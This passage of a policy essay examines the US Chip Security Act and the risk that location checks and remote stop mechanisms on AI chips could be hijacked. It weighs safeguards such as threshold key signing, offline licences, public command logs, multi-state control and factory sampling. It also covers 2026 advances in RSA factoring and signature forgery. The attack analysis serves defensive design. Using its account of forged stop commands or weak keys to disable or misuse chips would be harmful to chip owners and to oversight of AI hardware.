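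The June amendment exempts chips inside the United States, but not those in allied countries. The August 2025 draft had no exemption for American chips. The change partly addresses an earlier warning from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy that the same chips would serve American government, military and infrastructure systems, where a flaw in the mechanism would be just as exploitable. But the exemption is only a legal one, so if Nvidia found it cheaper to ship one version of its firmware everywhere, American chips would carry the same code as exported ones. They would be safer if the mechanism were a separate program that American owners didn't have to install.

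The exemption may also create a diplomatic problem. The United States would be asking foreign customers to accept a feature that it doesn't impose at home, and their governments could respond with demands of their own. The amendment partly accounts for this by requiring Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with privacy laws or laws that keep data in the country. One likely solution is to store location data separately in each such country.

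### Critics and supporters

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote the fullest security criticism of the bill in 2025, but much of it concerns wording that has since been removed. The bill required a study of ways to modify chips' functionality, which the center took as a sign that manufacturers would end up installing a kill switch. The center also objected to checks on workloads and warned that extra components would slow chips and increase their power use. Huizenga's drafts had dropped the two studies by July 2025, and the June amendment rules out new location hardware.

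Its other warnings still apply. Location-checking software could contain flaws, and chips that stay in use for many years might never receive the fixes. The Center's account of Clipper is less reliable. It says the flaw that Blaze found "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", but the flaw helped users evade the government.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law began in 2017 inside the cybersecurity practice of Venable, a Washington law firm. It has 501(c)(6) tax status, which American trade associations use. Venable's *Cybersecurity Services* describes the similarly named Coalition for Cybersecurity Policy & Law as a group of security companies with "a single voice in influencing government policy". These ties are a reason to treat the Center as close to industry, but they don't show that Nvidia or any other chip maker paid for its criticism. The Center's arguments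 about the May 2025 text fairly described what that text allowed.

The chip industry has objected mainly on grounds of feasibility and sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible, and other technology trade groups predicted that the requirements would make American companies less competitive. CAIS Action Fund says the trade groups want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate, which it calls a trap because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. A trial on a few thousand chips in several countries would be a reasonable compromise, and would give hackers hired to test the system a real deployment to attack.

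Newsroom America relayed Representative Foster's account of a private admission by Nvidia's engineers, which undercuts the claim that location checks are infeasible. CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop", which makes Foster's account easier to believe. Neither statement shows whether the checks are safe from hijackers, because engineers can know how to build a system long before they know how to protect it.

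The bill's sponsors have concentrated on smuggling. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, stressed keeping chips from the Chinese military. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from industry feedback and technical advice from the Trump administration, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it would make chips harder to steal. None of the three discussed what an outsider might do with the mechanisms. FDD Action cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. Smuggling on that scale is a good reason to accept some added risk, particularly from methods as limited as audits and timing checks, but it would not justify adding a disable command, because a smuggler could avoid it by disconnecting the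 chips.

### The bill's status in December 2026

Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, so supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to attach the Act to that bill. *Tech* (2026), a news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks, one of the senators pushing for the chip measures, cited unnamed sources who said in July 2026 that the Senate's version would include the Act. It also reported that Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the Senate bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

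Negotiators were still working on a combined version in November, and Rehman expected the final text in December. A letter publicised by American Compass, a conservative think tank, urged them to keep the Chip Security Act and two related measures. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, gave his endorsement on 3 December. Political Wire noted that this was the first time he had signalled support for the chip bills. The wording could still change before a final vote. The provisions most relevant to hijacking are those on kill switches, the government's record of chips, and when Commerce must test for new vulnerabilities.

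## Safeguards against capture of the controls

Whatever wording Congress chooses, regulators and chip makers would decide how to build and run the controls. Several safeguards could make hijacking harder or less harmful, but each weakens enforcement, reduces speed or costs money.

### Leaving out the power to act

One safeguard is to build chips without a stop function, so that a hijacker has none to use. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a treaty under which chips would only produce evidence about how their owners use them. If a country cheated or withheld evidence, its chips would keep working, and the other countries would retaliate by ordinary means. Aarne and Petrie argue that this would add little to governments' power, because owners would know what each check revealed and could refuse it.

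With this safeguard, a thief gains less from each chip, which weakens the premise about concentrated targets. The thief could still copy records or forge evidence. The safeguard also limits enforcement, because the authority could find a smuggled chip but not stop it from working.

The maker could also add a stop function later through a firmware update. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie consider a "ratchet", under which the rules on a chip can only become more permissive. One way to do this is to let owners decline any update, but they could then decline security fixes too.

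### Splitting authority among key holders

Some governments will still want to be able to stop chips. They could use threshold authorisation, which requires at least m of n key holders to sign a command or licence before it is valid. This addresses the premises about accessible keys and concentrated targets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a short program for the check. The chip ignores signatures from anyone who is not a key holder and accepts the command or licence when m holders have signed. It counts each holder only once, so a thief with one key cannot reach m by submitting the same signature repeatedly.

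Suppose there are five holders, and a thief has an independent chance p of 5% a year of getting each one's key. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the thief needs at least three keys, and the chance of getting them is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

The 10 is the number of ways to pick three holders out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four. With a single holder, the chance would be 5%.

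The same formula gives the chance of a blockage, which occurs when three or more holders are unavailable at once and nobody can issue a licence. If each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, this again happens about 0.12% of the time.

| Signatures required | Chance of theft | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
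| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

The best number of required signatures depends on what the key holders are signing. A stop command should need four or five, because if too few holders sign, the chips only keep running. With licences, stolen keys mainly help smugglers, while too few signatures can stop honest owners' chips. An owner worried about hijacking would therefore want licences to need only one or two signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar for an international system, in which a licence from any one of several major states would be enough. An owner would lose the use of a chip only if all of those states refused, but any one of them could license smuggled chips.

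These figures apply only if the holders fail independently, and holders who share software can all fail at once. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. Without stealing the signers' keys, the hackers altered the web page that all the signers used so that the theft looked like a routine transfer, and the signers approved it.

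Even a small shared risk can outweigh all the others. Suppose that one percentage point of each holder's 5% risk comes from a flaw in software that all five use. The chance of theft under the 3-of-5 rule rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Under 5-of-5 it is still about 1%, so requiring more signatures barely helps. The holders would need different software, and each would need a separate way to check what they were signing.

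If all five holders are in the United States, a single law or court order could force them all to sign or forbid them from signing. Putting holders in several countries reduces that risk but gives foreign governments a chance to obstruct the system.

### Slow licences and offline keys

"Keys Under Doormats", a 2015 paper on law enforcement access to encrypted data, argued that the need for rapid access made it impractical to store keys offline or split them among several holders. A regulator that issued 90-day chip licences in quarterly batches would not have that problem. It could split the signing key among five holders and send them the list of chips a month before the old licences expired. Each holder would check and sign the list on a computer that had never been online. Three signatures would be enough, so the licences could still be issued if one holder was ill and another objected.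 If someone had tampered with the list, chip owners would have weeks to notice that their new licences didn't work before the old ones expired.

Isolated sites could receive their licences through a data diode, a one-way link, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests.

For a licensing system run this way, the premise that a powerful key must stay within reach largely fails. The cost is slow enforcement.

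Designs that need licences more often lose the advantage of keeping the signing key offline. At two licences per block per day, Petrie's embedded off-switches would need two billion licences a day for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, or about 23,000 a second. One signature could perhaps cover many blocks, but chips restart at all hours, so somebody would still have to keep a signing key online. An emergency stop command would also need an online key.

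### Delays and limits on each command

A chip could wait three days before carrying out a stop command, and warn its owner in the meantime. An honest owner could then complain, and the key holders could cancel the command. Cancelling a command should take fewer signatures than issuing one, since a mistaken cancellation only leaves a chip running. But the delay would give a smuggler three days to finish a job, and it would make the command useless against an AI system that had to be stopped within minutes.

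Limiting how many chips a thief can stop is harder, because a chip can't detect how many others have received the same command. The limit has to come from the keys or the equipment that holds them. If a maker divided 100,000 chips into 50 equal batches with a different key for each, a thief who stole one key could stop only 2,000 chips. The keys would have to be stored in different places, or a thief could take all 50 at once.

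The maker would also have to decide who gets each batch. If one company bought a whole batch, a thief could ruin it by stealing one key. If the maker mixed the batches, the same theft might disable 2% of every customer's chips, which a well-run data centre could cover with spares.

Alternatively, the authority could keep its key in a device that signs at most 500 stop commands a day. An intruder who took over the device would need 200 days to stop 100,000 chips. The limit works only if the intruder can't copy the key out of the device.

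### Open designs and records that owners can read

Published designs and hostile testing are meant to expose the hidden flaws that extra code and hardware can bring. Aarne and Petrie expect ordinary commercial designs to fall short on security, because chip makers cut back on security testing to beat their competitors to market and buyers can't easily judge the result. They prefer designs from open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish plans for security processors. Makers would have to give up some trade secrets, and attackers could read the plans too. Publication still seems worthwhile, because a foreign intelligence service can afford to take a chip apart anyway, while an independent researcher usually can't.

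Publishing a design doesn't guarantee scrutiny, however. Dual EC, the random-number generator in Juniper's firewalls, came from a public standard. Aarne and Petrie therefore want designers to justify every choice to experts from rival countries, so that those experts would notice any unexplained number. They also propose giving security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack.

To make covert use detectable, a chip could record every command it receives, who signed it and what it did, in a log that the owner can read and nobody can erase. The authority could also publish every command it signs. Chrome and Safari already reject most website certificates that lack proof of entry in public logs, so companies can check those logs for false certificates issued in their names. If chips likewise rejected unpublished stop commands, a thief would have to publish a command to use a stolen signing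 key, which would reveal the theft. A public list could tip off smugglers, but the authority could publish coded entries that only a chip's owner would recognise.

Logs are less helpful for showing that a key holder did not sign an update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a signature proves a holder signed, but proving the opposite would probably require evidence from every device containing the key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the signing device number each signature, which would prevent a holder from secretly approving two conflicting versions, but a thief who had copied the key to another machine could ignore the numbering.

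### Sharing control between states

The premise that other governments will demand the same power is the hardest to answer with engineering. The most developed attempt is a set of proposals commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a protective case with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could report on the chip's work or enforce rules about it.

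The case would erase the secrets inside if someone tried to open it, and might also permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This addresses much of the concern that hijackers could blow a chip's fuses, although an intruder inside the data centre could still trigger the mechanism.

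The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a few major states or blocs must all sign every rule change, so no single government can impose new restrictions on owners. But each version of the rules expires after perhaps three months, and chips lock if they don't have a new one. A state could therefore make demands by threatening to withhold its signature and let everyone's chips lock. It might do this after finding a way to free its own chips from the controls.

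To make lockouts less likely, Aarne and Petrie propose letting fewer approvers extend the existing rules. Suppose each of three approvers has a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign. If all must sign, the chance of a lockout is about 14%. If any two can extend the old rules, it falls to 0.7%. These figures assume that refusals are independent, which real ones wouldn't be, and two states could still team up against the third. Letting a single approver extend the rules would prevent this, but that state could then secretly keep older, looser rules in force in its own data centres.

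Another option is to require k of n votes for a change. A state can then block a change alone only if it holds more than n − k votes. If a change needs seven of 10 votes, for example, blocking it takes four. The others could outvote a state with fewer and slow a type of chip used mainly by that state's companies. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a fallback that would always allow small-scale computing, even after the rules expired. This would limit what any hijacker or government could take away. However, the paper notes that nobody could fix a security flaw in an irrevocable fallback without the users' cooperation.

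Rival blocs that distrusted each other's hardware could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock if the two processors' results differed. A backdoor in one processor then couldn't secretly change the result, but an attacker who corrupted either one could stop the chip. Aarne and Petrie reject the simpler plan of letting one bloc build the guarantee processors for another's chips, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing function might let the builder restrict those chips.

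Most of this system does not exist. In April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* listed four unfinished projects: a case that reveals tampering, a trustworthy processor, an accurate record of the chip's calculations, and software to check that record against the rules. It estimated that the projects would cost $10 million to $100 million in total, and that deployment could take two to four years if the parts fitted existing machines easily. If makers had to build the system into new chips, replacing older chips in frontier development might take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

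A year later, Ansari found no prototype for the related idea of requiring several parties to approve a training run, and classed it as speculative. Ansari lists basic questions that nobody has answered, including how to manage the keys and what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. The second question is critical for owners because the answer determines whether their chips keep running during a dispute. Ansari also warns that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure.

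### Hidden changes during manufacture

Publishing a chip's design offers no protection if the factory builds something else. Someone with access to the final plans or the production line could add a small circuit that accepts an extra key, or that stops the chip when it receives a secret message. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews threats from design through manufacture and concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. It proposes combining several, applying the strictest to the most critical chips, and bringing in neutral verifiers.

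One countermeasure is to take finished chips apart and compare them with the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in 1,000. If k chips have been altered, the chance of sampling at least one is

1 − 0.999ᵏ,

or 63% for 1,000 altered chips and 95% for 3,000. These odds would worry a state that planned to sabotage a whole country's chips. A spy who altered only 100 would escape the sample about 90% of the time, and inspectors might not recognise an altered chip even if they sampled one.

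Aarne and Petrie propose assigning chips to customers at random, which would make such small operations harder. If a million chips included 100 altered ones, a laboratory that bought 10,000 would receive one on average, and the spy couldn't choose where the others went. Testing one chip in 1,000 would also be fairly cheap. Even if inspectors destroyed every chip they tested, the loss would be 0.1% of production, plus the cost of the inspections.

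### Flaws that no update can repair

Some security flaws can't be repaired after a chip is made because they are in its circuits or in start-up code permanently written at the factory. In 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. It let anyone with physical access to a console run unauthorised software. Nvidia could correct new chips, but nobody could repair the millions of consoles already sold. The flaw mostly helped owners evade Nintendo's restrictions. A similar flaw in how an AI chip verifies remote stop commands could be far more dangerous, because an attacker might be able to exploit it over a network.

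Owners of a flawed AI chip could try to disconnect it, replace it, or filter out harmful messages before they reach it, but none of these options is attractive to a company with 100,000 chips.

Fixed circuits also keep intruders out, so a sensible compromise is to fix only a small signature check in the hardware and leave the rest of the control in firmware. The maker could also build in several public keys and keep the matching secret keys in separate vaults. If a thief copied one secret key, the holders of the others could sign an order for chips to reject signatures made with it. Retiring a key would need approval from a minimum number of key holders, since someone who retired every key would permanently disable the chips' licensing.

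Spare keys don't help if the mathematics behind the signatures fails. Ansari notes that owners have to replace hardware when a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete. AI made that problem much more urgent in 2026.

### What AI changed in 2026

An RSA signature is secure only while nobody can factor its public number into two primes. Before September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. On 3 September, Eric Lu announced that he had factored one with 862 bits (Cook, *New RSA number factored*, 2026). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis published the factors of an 896-bit number, having found them with Anthropic's model Claude (*RSA-896*, 2026). Ivezic reported that the work ran on idle graphics chips and that ordinary computers still could not break 2,048-bit keys (*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

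Chip makers can't remove a key from finished circuits, so designers should be wary of relying on one that must stay secure for the life of the hardware. McPherrin (2026), in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, searched for old keys weak enough to break on a desktop computer and found a 512-bit key that the Netscape browser trusted in March 1999 to verify websites' identities. Researchers factored a number of that size later that year. Netscape removed the key in 2002, which a browser maker can do with an update.

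Researchers showed in September how to forge some RSA signatures without factoring the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* describes the attack as practical against 1,024-bit keys. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to reduce the resources needed for such forgeries, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

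Longer keys may not be enough. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

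Petrie's main design for embedded off-switches uses elliptic-curve signatures. If attackers learned to forge these signatures, smugglers could write their own licences, but honest owners' chips would keep working. Forged firmware or stop commands would be worse for owners, because an attacker could disable chips without stealing the signing key. Splitting the key among five holders would not prevent this. Petrie's mixture of block designs would give some protection against forged licences, because some blocks would use other methods or no cryptography.

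The replacements are new "post-quantum" methods, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found don't affect the US government's standards for these methods. However, Anthropic also found a theoretical quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind several of those standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes the attack as far from practical. The group expected others to improve the attack, and recommended combining methods that use different mathematics and making each one easy to replace.

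Chip makers can follow the first recommendation by requiring two signatures made with unrelated methods, so that a forger has to break both. The second is harder to follow because an update that replaces a broken method must also be signed, and if the chip's permanent check relies only on the broken method, attackers can sign their own updates. The permanent check therefore has to use both methods from the start, which requires more circuitry and longer messages.

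The same AI models can help attackers and defenders, but defenders benefit only if they find a flaw first and can fix it. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government, restricted access to them, and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027. Software companies can make such changes in months. Flaws in a chip's permanent circuits have to be found before the factory makes the chip, while the designer can still fix them.
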